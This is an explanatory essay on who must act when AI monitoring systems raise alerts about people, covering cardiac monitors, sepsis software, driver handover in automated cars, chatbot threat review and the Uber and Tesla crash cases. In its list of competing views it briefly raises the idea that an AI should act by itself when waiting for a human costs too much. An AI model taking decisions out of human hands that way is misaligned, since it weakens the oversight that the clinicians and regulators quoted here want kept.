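# Who must act when an AI monitor raises an alert about a person

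## How a monitoring alert passes from a machine to a person

AI monitoring systems track a person's body, behaviour or words and send a message, called an *alert*, when they detect a sign of danger. Heart patches look for abnormal rhythms, cameras in cars track whether the driver is paying attention, and chatbot companies run software over their users' conversations to look for threats. The patient, driver or user is the *monitored person*. After an alert, somebody has to call an ambulance, take the wheel or call the police. If nobody does and harm follows, people disagree about who should have acted.

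The *vendor* builds the monitoring system and often runs it. The *deployer*, such as a hospital, uses it. The *recipient*, perhaps a nurse or a technician, receives the alert. These roles can overlap. A chatbot company is usually both vendor and deployer, and its own staff receive the alerts.

### An abnormal rhythm at 2 a.m.

Suppose a patient goes home wearing an adhesive chest patch that records the heart's electrical signal (an electrocardiogram, or ECG). A small transmitter called a gateway sends suspicious stretches of the recording to the vendor's monitoring centre, where technicians check them and notify the doctor if the rhythm is dangerous. At 2 a.m., while the patient is asleep, the heart goes into ventricular tachycardia, a fast, potentially fatal rhythm that starts in the lower chambers.

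An alert depends first on the sensor, which can fail for mundane reasons. US Food and Drug Administration inspectors at iRhythm, which makes a patch called the Zio AT, found service tickets for electrodes that had lost contact with the body and for gateways that had gone 4 or 24 hours without reaching the company's servers. FDA (2022) faulted the company for not treating such tickets as complaints. Patients can also have trouble with the equipment. *Clinical practice of continuous rhythm monitoring after embolic stroke of undetermined source* (2024) followed 172 people with monitors under the skin, and 30 of them never got the home equipment working and transmitting regularly.

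Next, a model classifies the rhythms in the signal as normal or abnormal. Its *sensitivity* is the share of real events it catches, and its *specificity* is the share of normal stretches for which it raises no alert. *Artificial intelligence for direct-to-physician reporting of ambulatory electrocardiography* (2025) compared an AI model with certified technicians, using the judgments of cardiologist panels as the reference standard. The model's sensitivity for critical arrhythmias was 98.6%, compared with 80.3% for the technicians, but it also raised more false alarms, about 12 per 1,000 patient-days compared with 5.

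A doctor woken by an alert cares most about the *positive predictive value*, the share of alerts that turn out to be right. It can be low even for a good model, because real events are rare. *Clinical practice of continuous rhythm monitoring after embolic stroke of undetermined source* reports 48 alarms for atrial fibrillation (an irregular rhythm that can cause strokes) that led to a first diagnosis and 1,121 false alarms in patients without a diagnosis, a positive predictive value of about 4%. The study classed only 6.3% of all its atrial fibrillation alarms as false, but that total includes 16,573 alarms from patients whom doctors had already diagnosed, so the 4% figure is the one that matters for a patient's first alarm.

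Many models estimate a risk, and the system sends an alert only when the estimate reaches a *threshold*. Whoever sets the threshold therefore also decides which cases produce no alert. Mello's *Liability and Risk Management for Using AI Tools* gives an invented example. Nurses at a hospital used to screen every patient for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, at the start of each shift. The hospital then adopted software that scans patient records every 15 minutes and alerts the nurse when it puts the risk of sepsis at 25% or more. One patient, Mr. Park, already has unusual vital signs because of his other conditions and recent surgery. He becomes septic, but the software sends no alert, and by the time the nurse notices, it is too late to save him.

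With heart monitors, doctors, vendors and clinics all make that choice. The doctor who prescribes a Zio AT specifies on a form which rhythms call for immediate notice. Vendors can also filter episodes. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Insertable Cardiac Monitors on Device Clinic Workflow* (2025) describes cloud software that removes those it classifies as false before any clinician sees them. Clinics change the settings too. *Sane Approach to Optimizing the Workload in Remote Monitoring* (Sane, Jäntti and colleagues, 2025) describes how a team at Helsinki University Hospital turned off every alert it considered clinically irrelevant. As a safety check, the team reviewed the alerts and setting changes for patients who had died.

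Even if the 2 a.m. rhythm gets through all of this, the device must still transmit it. iRhythm's Zio AT could transmit 500 automatically detected events and 100 that the patient triggered, and then it stopped. According to FDA's *Warning Letter* (2023), nobody told patients that the limit existed or that they had reached it. The patient manual said that the patch and gateway do not flash or make noise when working normally, so a device that had stopped transmitting looked the same as a working one. The inspectors counted 28 complaints since June 2019 about serious episodes that the limit had kept from doctors while the patient was still wearing the patch. In one case, a doctor had asked to be notified "Immediately" but was notified eight days after the rhythm that killed the patient. Other recordings went unread because a registration form lacked billing or insurance details.

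iRhythm answered that the limit was a feature of the design and that Medicare's billing rules required the registration data. FDA accepted neither as an answer to the problem. It cleared a version of the device in October 2024, as the letter from FDA (2024) records.

FDA's *Outpatient Telemetry Correction* reports that from July 2022 to July 2024, some events flagged by an algorithm reached Philips's computers but never reached a technician. The agency knows of 109 injuries and 2 deaths related to this failure. Philips attributes it to a software configuration issue and says that the service now works normally.

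An alert may arrive when nobody is available to read it. Alerts from implanted devices such as pacemakers usually go to a hospital clinic. Sheahen, O'hagan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 50 such clinics in Australia and New Zealand for *Utilization and implementation of remote monitoring of cardiac implantable electronic devices*. Of the 21 Australian public clinics that said how often they looked at alerts, 20 did so only on weekdays. At those 20 clinics, an alert sent on a Saturday waits until Monday. This is not necessarily neglect, since implanted devices typically transmit once a day, and Sheahen and colleagues write that there is no evidence that immediate review improves outcomes.

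The greater danger may be that patients think someone is always watching their data. The Japanese Heart Rhythm Society's *Expert Consensus Statement* (Watanabe, Nishii and colleagues, 2026) advises clinics to tell patients that remote monitoring is not an emergency service, that staff do not review the data continuously, and that patients with symptoms should seek care themselves.

A recipient who sees the alert must then phone the patient, send an ambulance or *escalate*, which means passing the finding to someone with more power to act or taking a stronger step. *Integrating remote CIED monitoring into heart failure care* (2026) recommends that each centre write down when staff review alerts, what justifies contacting a patient and who does each task. Without such a protocol, a technician can leave a doctor a voicemail about an alert and reasonably consider the job done, even though the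 doctor has not heard the message and does not know about the alert.

The record comes last and matters mainly afterwards, when somebody asks who knew what and when. It can also be wrong. iRhythm reused circuit boards from returned devices without always erasing the previous patient's data, and the activation time in one returned patch did not match the time its gateway had transmitted.

### The same chain in a car and in a chatbot company

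A driver's duties depend on the car's level of automation. In NHTSA's *Levels of Automation*, a chart from the US road safety agency, the human drives and monitors the road at Levels 0, 1 and 2. At Level 0 the car provides momentary help, such as warnings or emergency braking. At Level 1 it also continuously controls either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it controls both. At Level 3 the car drives itself under set conditions, and the human must take over on request. At Level 4 it needs no driver within limited service areas, and at Level 5 it needs none anywhere.

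Level 2 systems assist the driver and never replace one, so responsibility for control stays with the driver, according to the United Nations rule on driver assistance published on EUR-Lex. At Level 3, responsibility can legally transfer to the system, and it must later return to the driver. The alert is meant to prompt this *handover*.

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets out how an alert reaches the driver in cars that keep their own lane on motorway-type roads. When sensors pick up roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings, the system issues a "transition demand", asking the driver to take over, and any film or game on the car's built-in screens switches off at once. If the driver does not respond, the car carries out a minimum risk manoeuvre, which can mean coming to a stop. A recorder stores the exchanges between car and driver.

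The driver may fail to take over because they are asleep, or awake but slow to grasp what is happening. Alliance for Automotive Innovation's *Level 3 Automated Driving* notes that the driver must also take over after some mechanical failures, even if the system has not issued a request. China will require Level 3 cars to monitor whether the driver is able to take over, under a mandatory standard due in July 2027, as 蔺 (2026) reported in *L3级自动驾驶系统须配驾驶人接管监测*. Mercedes and BMW are leaving Level 3 for now, according to *Autonome Auto-Zukunft*, an article in the German trade publication Autohaus.

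At a chatbot company, an alert might begin with a user writing at length about shooting people at a particular school. Software scores the messages and, if the score passes a threshold, puts the conversation in a queue for a human reviewer. The reviewer can do nothing, close the account, or report the user to the police without being asked, which is called *proactive referral*. The software may have flagged a crime novel, or the reviewer may dismiss a real plan as fiction. Before the 2026 shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI closed the attacker's account without telling the police.

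A driver has seconds to respond, while a reviewer has hours and sometimes days, which gives the reviewer time to think but makes a failure to act harder to excuse. The patient agreed to wear the patch and the driver switched the system on, but the chatbot user may not know that anyone reads the messages, and the people in danger may be strangers who have never used the product. If no human responds, the car can brake, but the patch cannot treat a heart, and closing an account does not stop its owner from buying a gun.

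### Three senses of "responsible"

Much of the disagreement about alerts comes from using "responsible" to mean three things. It can mean that a person *has the task*, as when a technician's job is to check the queue tonight. It can mean that a person *deserves blame* for how things went. It can also mean that a person or company *owes compensation* to whoever was harmed.

Definitions in the field tend to combine these senses. *Accountability Framework for Healthcare AI Systems* (Bagave, Westberg and colleagues, 2025) adopts a definition that covers at least two of them: having to answer for one's actions or inaction, and being responsible for the consequences. It does distinguish forward-looking from backward-looking accountability. It also reports an argument that accountability requires control over a decision and awareness of its consequences, conditions that a clinician relying on an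 opaque model may not meet.

The Philips case shows that the task of responding and the blame for a failure can fall to different people. The technicians had the task of reviewing flagged events, but nobody could fairly blame them for missing events that never reached them because Philips's own application had misrouted them. Philips said that it would not contact patients, and the correction notice left that task to their doctors, who had not caused the fault. A task can also outlast the event that created it. Varma (2023), in *Highlights from the 2023 HRS/EHRA/APHRS/LAHRS expert consensus statement on practical management*, writes that implanting a heart device begins "an indefinite responsibility for follow-up", and adds that much of the work is unrecognised and under-resourced.

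Courts deal mostly with compensation, and they often use three legal ideas. *Negligence* is a failure to take reasonable care that harms someone to whom one owed that care. A person suing for negligence must show a duty, a breach of it, an injury, and that the breach caused the injury. *Product liability* makes a manufacturer pay for harm from a defective product, sometimes without proof that anyone was careless. *Shared fault* lets a court reduce or refuse an injured person's compensation according to that person's own part in the harm. Mello sees difficulties at nearly every point when these ideas are applied to AI. For example, it is unclear whether a developer owes patients a duty when a human makes the final decision, or whether courts will treat software as a product.

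### What a time stamp changes

Before remote monitoring, clinicians were usually not at fault for failing to act on a dangerous heart rhythm between appointments, because they didn't know about it. In the TRUST trial, which Watanabe and colleagues summarise, doctors monitored one group of patients with implanted defibrillators through clinic visits four times a year and another through daily automatic transmissions. The median delay before doctors acted on an arrhythmia was 1 day in the second group and 35.5 days in the first, where no clinician knew about the arrhythmia for most of that time.

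With continuous monitoring, people can no longer use that excuse. A server records when the event happened, when the message went out and when somebody opened it. FDA's inspectors could write "8 days" only because both dates were on file. A Level 3 car's recorder can show whether the driver responded to the demand to take over, and a chatbot company's logs can show that a reviewer read a threat and closed the case.

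Still, a record is weaker evidence than it looks. Events at Philips sat in the system for up to two years without a technician reading them, so it is hard to say that anyone "knew" about them, though one can ask why nobody checked. A time stamp can also show that there was a delay, but not that the delay did harm. If prompt review of a given kind of alert makes no difference to patients, a weekend's wait may look terrible in court even though it changed nothing.

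So the danger is on record, and the question is who had to act on it. Five answers compete:

- The recipient must act, because the alert reached someone who could help.
- The company behind the system must see that someone acts, because it designed the chain and profits from it.
- The monitored person must act, as an adult who knows about the risk and is closest to it.
- Nobody should have to work this out at 2 a.m.; a rule should assign each step in advance.
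- The AI should act by itself when waiting for a human would cost too much.

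## The view that whoever receives the alert is responsible

The case for holding the recipient responsible is that the recipient has the training to understand the alert, knows the patient and can act on it. A nurse who receives a sepsis alert can go to the patient, retake their blood pressure and phone a doctor. The nurse may also have information the software lacks, for example that this patient always has a fast pulse. The company that wrote the software can do none of this in time to help.

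Another argument for making one person answerable is practical. When an alert goes to a whole team, each member can assume that somebody else has dealt with it. One clinician interviewed for *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* thought that being the only person with access to a patient's risk score would be "a major liability", and that with a care team the liability would be smaller or would fall on everybody. Sharing liability may reassure the clinician, but it gives the patient reason to worry that nobody will act.

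The Federation of State Medical Boards (FSMB), which represents the boards that license and discipline doctors in the United States, comes close to this view. In *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice* (2024), it calls the physician "ultimately responsible" for the use of AI and says that physicians who choose to use it "accept responsibility for responding appropriately to the AI's recommendations".

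### What a doctor owes once the data arrive

Courts have had little chance to apply malpractice law to remote monitoring. Patrinos, in *The Virtual Physician*, describes a November 2023 search of a Canadian legal database that found no cases on the subject. Lawyers therefore have to reason from older cases about laboratory results and care after surgery.

The doctor's duty starts before the first alert. Patrinos explained in *Medical Liability and the Use of Remote Patient Monitoring* (2023) that in common-law Canada, the relationship between doctor and patient generally begins when the doctor agrees to treat the patient. A doctor who prescribes a monitor has already done that. In the United States, according to Simon and Kesselheim's *Physician and Device Manufacturer Tort Liability for Remote Patient Monitoring Devices* (2024), a doctor who prescribes or recommends a monitor must understand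 its limitations, know how and when the practice will look at the data, and explain this to the patient. A doctor who wants the data only for a fuller picture of the patient's health, and does not plan to answer alerts as they arrive, should say so and keep a record of the conversation. This probably doesn't excuse every delay, but it does keep the patient from assuming that someone is watching for alerts.

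Some recipients are not professionals. Empatica's Embrace2, a bracelet that detects seizures, alerts caregivers named in advance. Simon and Kesselheim think that a caregiver who fails to respond, perhaps because their phone was off, could be liable. If the patient never told the caregiver to expect alerts, the fault may be the patient's. The patient might also sue the doctor for prescribing a bracelet that could only alert someone unable to help in time. A relative who receives an alert lacks a professional's training, so there is much less reason to hold them responsible.

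Whether a doctor has breached the duty depends on the standard of care. Under the traditional American test, a jury asks what doctors in that field actually do, so a cardiologist can probably leave alerts until Monday if all their colleagues do. Mello cites a newer test in the 2024 *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, a summary of American law that courts may adopt. Under this test, the standard is what the profession regards as competent care, and it is no defence that many others "render similarly deficient care". Patrinos writes that in Canada, following approved practice normally protects a doctor unless the practice is so obviously risky that a person without clinical expertise could call it negligent.

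A doctor can't avoid liability just by not opening the alert. In *Braun Estate v Vaughan*, a case about laboratory results, the Manitoba Court of Appeal held that physicians must have "reasonably effective" systems for reviewing and following up results. Patrinos thinks the ruling is likely to matter for monitoring data too. If so, whether the doctor had a reasonable way of finding out about the arrhythmia would matter more than whether the doctor knew about it. One clinician in *Clinical implementation of suicide risk prediction models in healthcare* imagined being off sick for a few days while a patient's score showed a risk, nobody acted and the patient died. Under *Braun Estate*, a court would ask what arrangements the clinic had made for those days.

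The doctor can have nurses or technicians watch the screen but keeps ultimate responsibility for the treatment. Patrinos expects courts to ask whether these staff had suitable training and a clear way to reach the doctor, and how closely the doctor supervised them. Somebody must also look at trends, because a patient can get worse gradually without setting off an alert.

How fast the doctor must respond will depend on how serious the finding is. Patrinos doubts that courts will expect the same speed for a patient at home as for one in a hospital bed. *Risks Associated with Remote Patient Monitoring Systems*, an article from the malpractice insurer COPIC, describes a dispute that shows what a defence might look like. In March 2025 a 61-year-old woman with heart failure and atrial fibrillation complained that she had suffered a stroke because her cardiologist had not responded to arrhythmias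 on her Holter monitor, a portable ECG recorder. The cardiologist answered that his physician assistants read the critical event reports every day and told him immediately about any concerns, and that he read all the Holter reports bi-weekly. He had also seen her after the monitoring period and referred her for ablation, a procedure that destroys the tissue causing the abnormal rhythm. His schedule is good evidence that he had a system for reviewing reports, but it does not show what anyone did about her recordings.

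Even when the breach is clear, the patient must prove that it caused the harm. Patrinos gives the example of a heart patient whose device should send vital signs twice a day but malfunctions and sends nothing for several days. Neither the doctor nor the nurses notice, and the patient has a heart attack. The patient must show that prompt treatment would more likely than not have prevented the heart attack. In Canada, losing a chance of a better outcome is not enough, so the claim fails if prompt treatment would have given the patient only a 40% chance of avoiding it. The malfunction also makes the case harder to prove, because nobody knows what the missing readings would have shown.

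The law also does not need a single culprit. When there are several defendants, the Ontario Court of Appeal asks whether the team's negligence as a whole caused the injury, then whether each defendant's negligence was necessary to cause it, and finally how to divide liability among them. The argument for making one person answerable is therefore weak for deciding compensation but much stronger for deciding who has the task, since a hospital can still make one technician responsible for the night's queue.

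### When the alert and the bedside disagree

Mello's sepsis example is awkward for this view, because the software never sent the nurse, Ms. Dee, an alert about Mr. Park. If responsibility comes with the alert, Dee had none, even though she was probably best placed to notice that he was getting worse.

Mello asks whether Dee should have observed Mr. Park more closely. She also asks whether the hospital should have told nurses to use the software only as a supplement to their existing screening, and what it told them about the software's performance. If the hospital let the software replace the old screening and did not mention that it might miss patients with unusual vital signs, most of the blame seems to belong to the hospital. If it told nurses to keep screening and Dee stopped, she is much more to blame. Mr. Park's family might still struggle to prove causation, since the old risk calculator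 was less accurate than the software and might also have missed him because of his unusual vital signs.

Now suppose the alert does go off, with an estimated risk at the 25% threshold, and Dee finds Mr. Park sitting up and chatting. If the software's estimates are accurate, three out of four patients with that score do not have sepsis, so her impression that he is fine is probably right. But a one-in-four chance of a condition that could kill him is far too high to dismiss because he seems cheerful. She owes him a second look, which might mean repeating his vital signs, asking a doctor about blood tests and coming back sooner than planned, but the alert alone doesn't oblige her to treat him for sepsis.

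If she still thinks the alert is wrong, she should write down why. Mello advises recording the software's inputs, output and version, along with the reasons for accepting or rejecting its recommendation. FSMB says a doctor who departs from the AI's advice should document the rationale, and one who follows it without a rationale may fall below the standard of care even if the patient does well. Even if the software is too complex to explain step by step, FSMB says the doctor should be able to give a reasonable interpretation of how it reached its output. This guidance is for physicians, but it would be odd to expect less of a nurse who overrides a sepsis alert.

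The opposite disagreement, where Mr. Park looks ill but there is no alert, may be more dangerous. Dee can infer only that the software's estimate is below 25%, and it could be 24%. *Toward a human-centered digital ecosystem*, a 2026 paper on monitoring infections in hospitals, uses the term "false reassurance" for the risk that clinicians will stop using their own judgment when no alert appears. A nurse who thinks a patient is deteriorating should call a doctor whether or not there is an alert.

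### A normal result from a monitor that fell off

A recipient can also get a reassuring report that is wrong. *Telehealth From the Field*, a case study by Boisvert and Anguilm from the malpractice insurer The Doctors Company, describes a patient with a history of arrhythmia whose doctor recommended a mailed heart monitor. The patient was moving house and put the box aside for several weeks. When the patient put the monitor on, it fell off after a few hours and kept falling off. After several calls to the manufacturer, the patient gave up and mailed it back.

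A week later, the doctor sent the patient a letter saying the results were normal. The manufacturer had analysed the data and written the report, and the doctor had passed it on without knowing that the patient had never completed the monitoring. When the doctor asked how an incomplete recording could be normal, the manufacturer had no satisfactory answer.

Boisvert and Anguilm expect doctors to do more than read such reports. When another company analyses the data, they want the doctor to make sure that it interprets recordings rigorously, passes on critical findings quickly and reviews the quality of its own work. They also recommend checking with patients during the monitoring period that the device has arrived and is in use.

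A phone call to the patient would have taken little effort and would have caught the mistake. Auditing a manufacturer's analysis is much harder, and it's difficult to see how a small practice could do it well. An insurer has a reason to recommend more caution than the law requires, because it pays when its doctors lose malpractice suits. The case includes no mention of physical injury, and without one a malpractice claim would have failed. But the patient lost confidence in the doctor and did not return.

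### What professional bodies say now

FSMB holds the physician responsible partly because medical boards regulate physicians and have no authority over the software. It also wants hospitals and insurers that select AI tools to educate doctors about them, share reports on their performance and review them regularly, and it wants developers to build tools that boards can audit. But if a board finds a hospital's training inadequate, it can still discipline only the doctor.

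Other professional bodies want doctors to stay in charge. The American College of Physicians adopted a policy in June 2024 that predictive AI should complement and not replace physicians' decisions, according to ACP's *Quick Look*. The American Medical Association adopted new policies in June 2026. It describes AI as an assistive tool that should remain under physicians' oversight and not make decisions autonomously. These statements settle who should make the decision, but they are less helpful about who should pay when a doctor makes a reasonable decision using bad software.

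FSMB has since turned to cases that its 2024 guidance handles less well. In May 2026 it set up a group to draft recommendations on regulating AI in medicine, with particular emphasis on tools that work with little or no direct supervision by a physician (*Federation of State Medical Boards Announces New Workgroup*, 2026). If no doctor sees the output, there may be no recipient to hold responsible. Earlier that month FSMB approved a report on third-party influence over physicians' clinical judgment, including restrictive employment arrangements, according to Hooper Lundy's *FSMB Sharpens Regulator Focus on Corporate Influence*. The report is relevant to alerts because an employer that sets the number of staff reading them also determines how much attention each one gets.

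Individual clinicians disagree about how much liability they should accept. In *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, one psychiatrist thought that a psychiatrist who trusted the machine would still be at fault if the patient died by suicide. In *Perspectives of Health Care Professionals on the Use of AI*, a British interview study, 3 of 20 clinicians worried about the legal consequences of not following an AI recommendation. One of them, a general practitioner, would feel comfortable only if the technology company took liability for its mistakes.

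### Clinicians as "liability sinks"

That general practitioner's worry is the main objection to making the recipient responsible. In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) fear that clinicians will absorb legal liability for systems they did not design and cannot fully understand, much as a heat sink draws heat away from the rest of a machine. Under guidance from the National Health Service in England, a health professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. Lawton, who heads clinical AI at an English hospital trust, lists being "a potential liability sink" as a competing interest.

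The clinician is also the easiest person to sue. A patient who sues the software company has to identify a defect in an opaque product, whereas Lawton and colleagues argue that a negligence claim against the clinician needs less evidence and simpler proof of causation. The hospital will usually pay, because English law makes employers liable for their employees' negligence (*vicarious liability*). But the patient must first prove that the clinician was at fault. The clinician can then ask the software company to contribute, though its contract may exclude this.

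Smith, Birchley and Ives (2023), in *Artificial intelligence in clinical decision‐making*, argue that it matters whom the patient sues even if the hospital pays the damages, because a lawsuit can harm a clinician personally and professionally. They also think that a software company has less reason to fix its product if it is unlikely to be held liable. Lawton and colleagues add that clinicians often cope with a mistake by learning from it, which is hard if nobody can explain why the AI made it.

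One argument for this view is that the clinician controls the final decision. Smith and colleagues present it fairly before arguing against it. Doctors have always taken advice from colleagues and machines, and being in charge includes recognising when that advice is bad. On this argument, a doctor who fails to notice bad advice, or notices and follows it anyway, is responsible.

Smith and colleagues accept this view for advice from people, because a doctor can ask a colleague to explain, but not for advice from opaque AI. A hospital uses such a system because it is supposed to find things that clinicians miss, so a clinician who disagrees with it can't easily tell which of them is wrong. The clinician also may not be free to ignore it if the hospital has paid for it, the insurer expects doctors to use it and the patient wants it. Smith and colleagues conclude that clinicians and software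 companies should share moral responsibility.

This seems right for many treatment recommendations, but less so for monitoring alerts, which are often easier to check. A doctor who receives an alert about ventricular tachycardia can look at the ECG recording, and a nurse who receives a sepsis alert can examine the patient. Smith and colleagues concede that their argument is weaker when a clinician can understand the system's output. Lawton and colleagues favour systems that highlight relevant data or predict the effects of different choices and leave the decision to clinician and patient. They think clinicians would be more comfortable accepting liability for decisions they understand and control. An alert with the recording attached is fairly close to the kind of system they favour.

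A recipient who can check an alert, and has the time and authority to act on it, should answer for what happens next. It's much harder to defend holding that person responsible for the other steps in the process. The technicians at Philips could not review events that never reached them, and Dee did not choose the 25% threshold. A nurse with more alerts than time to check them does not meaningfully control the final decision, even if under hospital policy the decision is the nurse's.

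## The view that the company behind the system is responsible

The company that built the software can change it, but the nurse in Mello's example, who can check an alert, can't. The company decides what the system measures, what the alert looks and sounds like, and what the system does if nobody responds. It has the test results, so it usually knows better than its customers how often the system misses a real event. Its advertising affects how much people trust the product. It can also correct a fault for every user at once, whereas a hospital that teaches its nurses to work around the fault protects only its own patients.

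Making the company pay for injuries also spreads their cost over everyone who buys the product, instead of leaving it with the injured person.

The argument is weaker where the customer made the choice. The Helsinki team that turned off alerts it considered irrelevant is responsible for those settings, at least if the vendor explained them properly. The argument also concerns decisions that a company makes months or years before an alert, so it doesn't determine who must go to the patient when the alert comes. When a chatbot company receives the alerts from its own system, this argument and the previous one apply to the same company, as in the current suits against OpenAI.

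### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, worried that people tend to blame the nearest human for an accident. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), she describes cases in which people blamed an operator who had little control over an automated system. The title compares the operator to the crumple zone of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, because the operator takes the blame and so protects the technology.

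One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve had stuck open and coolant was escaping. The light on the control panel showed only whether the system had told the valve to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve had closed. Much of the early blame went to them, although the panel's design encouraged that reading.

The 2018 death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, is a harder case. Herzberg was pushing a bicycle across a road at night when an Uber test car hit her. The car was driving itself, and an Uber employee, Rafaela Vasquez, sat behind the wheel to take over if something went wrong.

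The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates serious transport accidents in the United States, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else. Each time, it discarded the record of her movements, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path. Uber had also programmed the car to wait one second before reacting to an emergency, to reduce false alarms, and had disabled Volvo's emergency braking while Uber's software was driving. The alert to Vasquez sounded 0.2 seconds before the impact, too late for anyone to act on it.

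But Vasquez's job was to watch the road without waiting for an alert. The NTSB concluded that the probable cause of the crash was that Vasquez had been looking at a phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and weak supervision of its test drivers as contributing factors. The company had reduced the crew from two people to one, and its managers rarely checked the video from inside the cars.

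Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash. In 2019 a county prosecutor found no basis for criminal charges against the company. A grand jury indicted its employee, Vasquez, for negligent homicide the following year, and in 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment and received three years of supervised probation.

Elish's idea fits this case only in part. Vasquez had real control, since a driver who was watching the road would probably have had time to react. But Uber had given one person the job of watching a car that nearly always drove well, and people are bad at staying attentive to such a task for hours. The criminal court had to decide whether Vasquez was guilty, and it could not assign Uber a share of the responsibility.

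### *Benavides v. Tesla*

A civil jury can find both the driver and the company at fault and divide the damages between them, as a federal jury in Florida did in *Benavides v. Tesla* after a crash involving Autopilot, Tesla's Level 2 system.

The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Omnibus Order on Motion for Summary Judgment and Daubert Motions* (2025) sets out the facts, most of them undisputed. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving home to Key Largo in a Tesla Model S with Autopilot on. The system limited the car to 45 miles per hour on that road, so he pressed the accelerator and reached 62. The parties disagreed about how much of Autopilot still worked while his foot was on the pedal. He dropped his phone and reached down for it. The car ran a stop sign at a T-junction and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe, pushing it into two people. Naibel Benavides Leon, who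 was 22, died, and her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo, was seriously injured.

McGee told the emergency operator that he hadn't been looking. He later agreed that he would have had a clear view of the junction from at least 1,000 feet away, about 11 seconds at that speed. He also knew that stopping at signs was his job and not the car's.

The car had one alert system for the driver's attention and another for obstacles. The attention monitor had given McGee five audible warnings on that trip and a "strikeout", which switches Autopilot off. But a driver could cancel a strikeout by shifting into park and back into drive, and McGee often did. He had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. Tesla's systems recorded them, but the company didn't retrain him or significantly restrict his use of Autopilot.

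The car detected the stop sign, the edge of the road, a pedestrian and the Tahoe, but it gave McGee no warning and did not brake. Tesla said it had designed the obstacle warning and the emergency brakes for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a stationary vehicle.

Florida courts use two tests for a defective design. Under the consumer-expectation test, a product is defective if it was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect when using it in a foreseeable way. Under the risk-utility test, it is defective if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger and the product was unreasonably unsafe without it. According to Marquette Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects*, the two main complaints about Autopilot are that drivers could switch it on where it couldn't operate safely, such as on a two-lane road with junctions, and that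 it did too little to make sure they were paying attention.

Tesla asked Judge Beth Bloom to end the case before trial, arguing that McGee alone had caused the crash. She refused because an injury can have more than one legal cause, and she found enough evidence for a jury to conclude that Autopilot's design had made drivers complacent. McGee testified at trial that he had expected the car to warn him and brake. "I trusted the technology too much," he said (Condon, 2025, *Tesla lawyers ask judge to throw out $243 million verdict*).

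On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. News reports gave different totals for the award because some included McGee's share. Hanson Bridgett's *Tesla's "Nuclear" Verdict* gives the compensatory damages before the split, from which the rest follows:

| | Benavides's family | Angulo | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $59.0 million | $70.0 million | $129.0 million |
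| Tesla's 33% | $19.5 million | $23.1 million | $42.6 million |
| McGee's 67% | $39.5 million | $46.9 million | $86.4 million |
| Punitive damages, Tesla only | shared | shared | $200.0 million |

Tesla therefore owes about $243 million. Law360's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* gives the verdict as $329 million, which is the full compensatory damages plus the punitive damages. McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs for an undisclosed sum and was not a defendant at the trial. Before the trial, Tesla had refused the plaintiffs' offer to settle for $60 million.

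Tesla might have paid nothing if the driver, McGee, had been the one hurt. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025) points out that most people who die in Autopilot crashes are the drivers, and that in most states a driver with 67% of the fault would collect nothing. Tesla would then have had much less reason to change anything, even though the design and the mistake would have been the same.

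The US regulator NHTSA had also concluded that the system's attention alerts did too little to keep drivers engaged and that the name Autopilot encouraged them to trust it too much. According to Fortune (2025), Tesla recalled 2.3 million cars over the problem in 2023. The recall shows that a company can apply a fix to every affected car at once, but the fix has to work. Tesla still did not confine Autopilot to suitable roads, and NHTSA opened a second investigation after 20 more crashes.

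### Tesla's appeal

In its motion to overturn the verdict, Tesla (2025) argued that carmakers "do not insure the world against harms caused by reckless drivers". It said that no car on sale in 2019 could have prevented this crash, and that no car would have stopped while the driver was pressing the accelerator. It also said that Autopilot met or exceeded industry standards and that Tesla had repeatedly warned drivers to stay attentive. Finally, it argued that the plaintiffs' lawyers had prejudiced the jury with Elon Musk's statements about future cars, dissimilar accidents and a false story about a cover-up of crash data.

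According to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict*, the judge sanctioned Tesla in October 2025 for "willful" and "deliberate" violations, after an independent researcher had recovered data that Tesla had told the plaintiffs did not exist. Tesla had described the late disclosure as a mistake. Even if it was, an injured person can't easily prove that an alert failed if the company holds the only record of it.

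In February 2026 Bloom upheld the verdict, writing that the trial evidence "more than supports" it, as Insurance Journal reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court for Florida, Georgia and Alabama. In July the attorneys general of those states and several business groups filed briefs supporting Tesla. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) lists the appeal as pending.

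The business groups are mainly concerned about how the verdict will affect other companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026), which three other trade associations joined, notes that the plaintiffs said this car needed road restrictions, camera monitoring and braking for objects outside the lane because it had Autopilot, not that every car needed them. Tesla could therefore have reduced its liability by leaving Autopilot out, even though driver assistance may save many lives. The brief adds that each extra feature has drawbacks. A car that brakes for objects outside its lane will sometimes brake for nothing, and the car behind may hit it. And if companies must warn people about obvious dangers, people will stop reading the warnings.

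The point about false braking is a good one, and setting the threshold on a heart monitor involves the same problem. But it doesn't apply to the plaintiffs' more modest proposals. A longer lockout after a strikeout would not have made the car brake. Restricting the system to suitable roads was also feasible in 2019, since General Motors already did this with its Super Cruise system, according to the plaintiffs' experts. The NTSB had recommended such limits to Tesla and five other carmakers after an earlier fatal crash, and Tesla had not replied.

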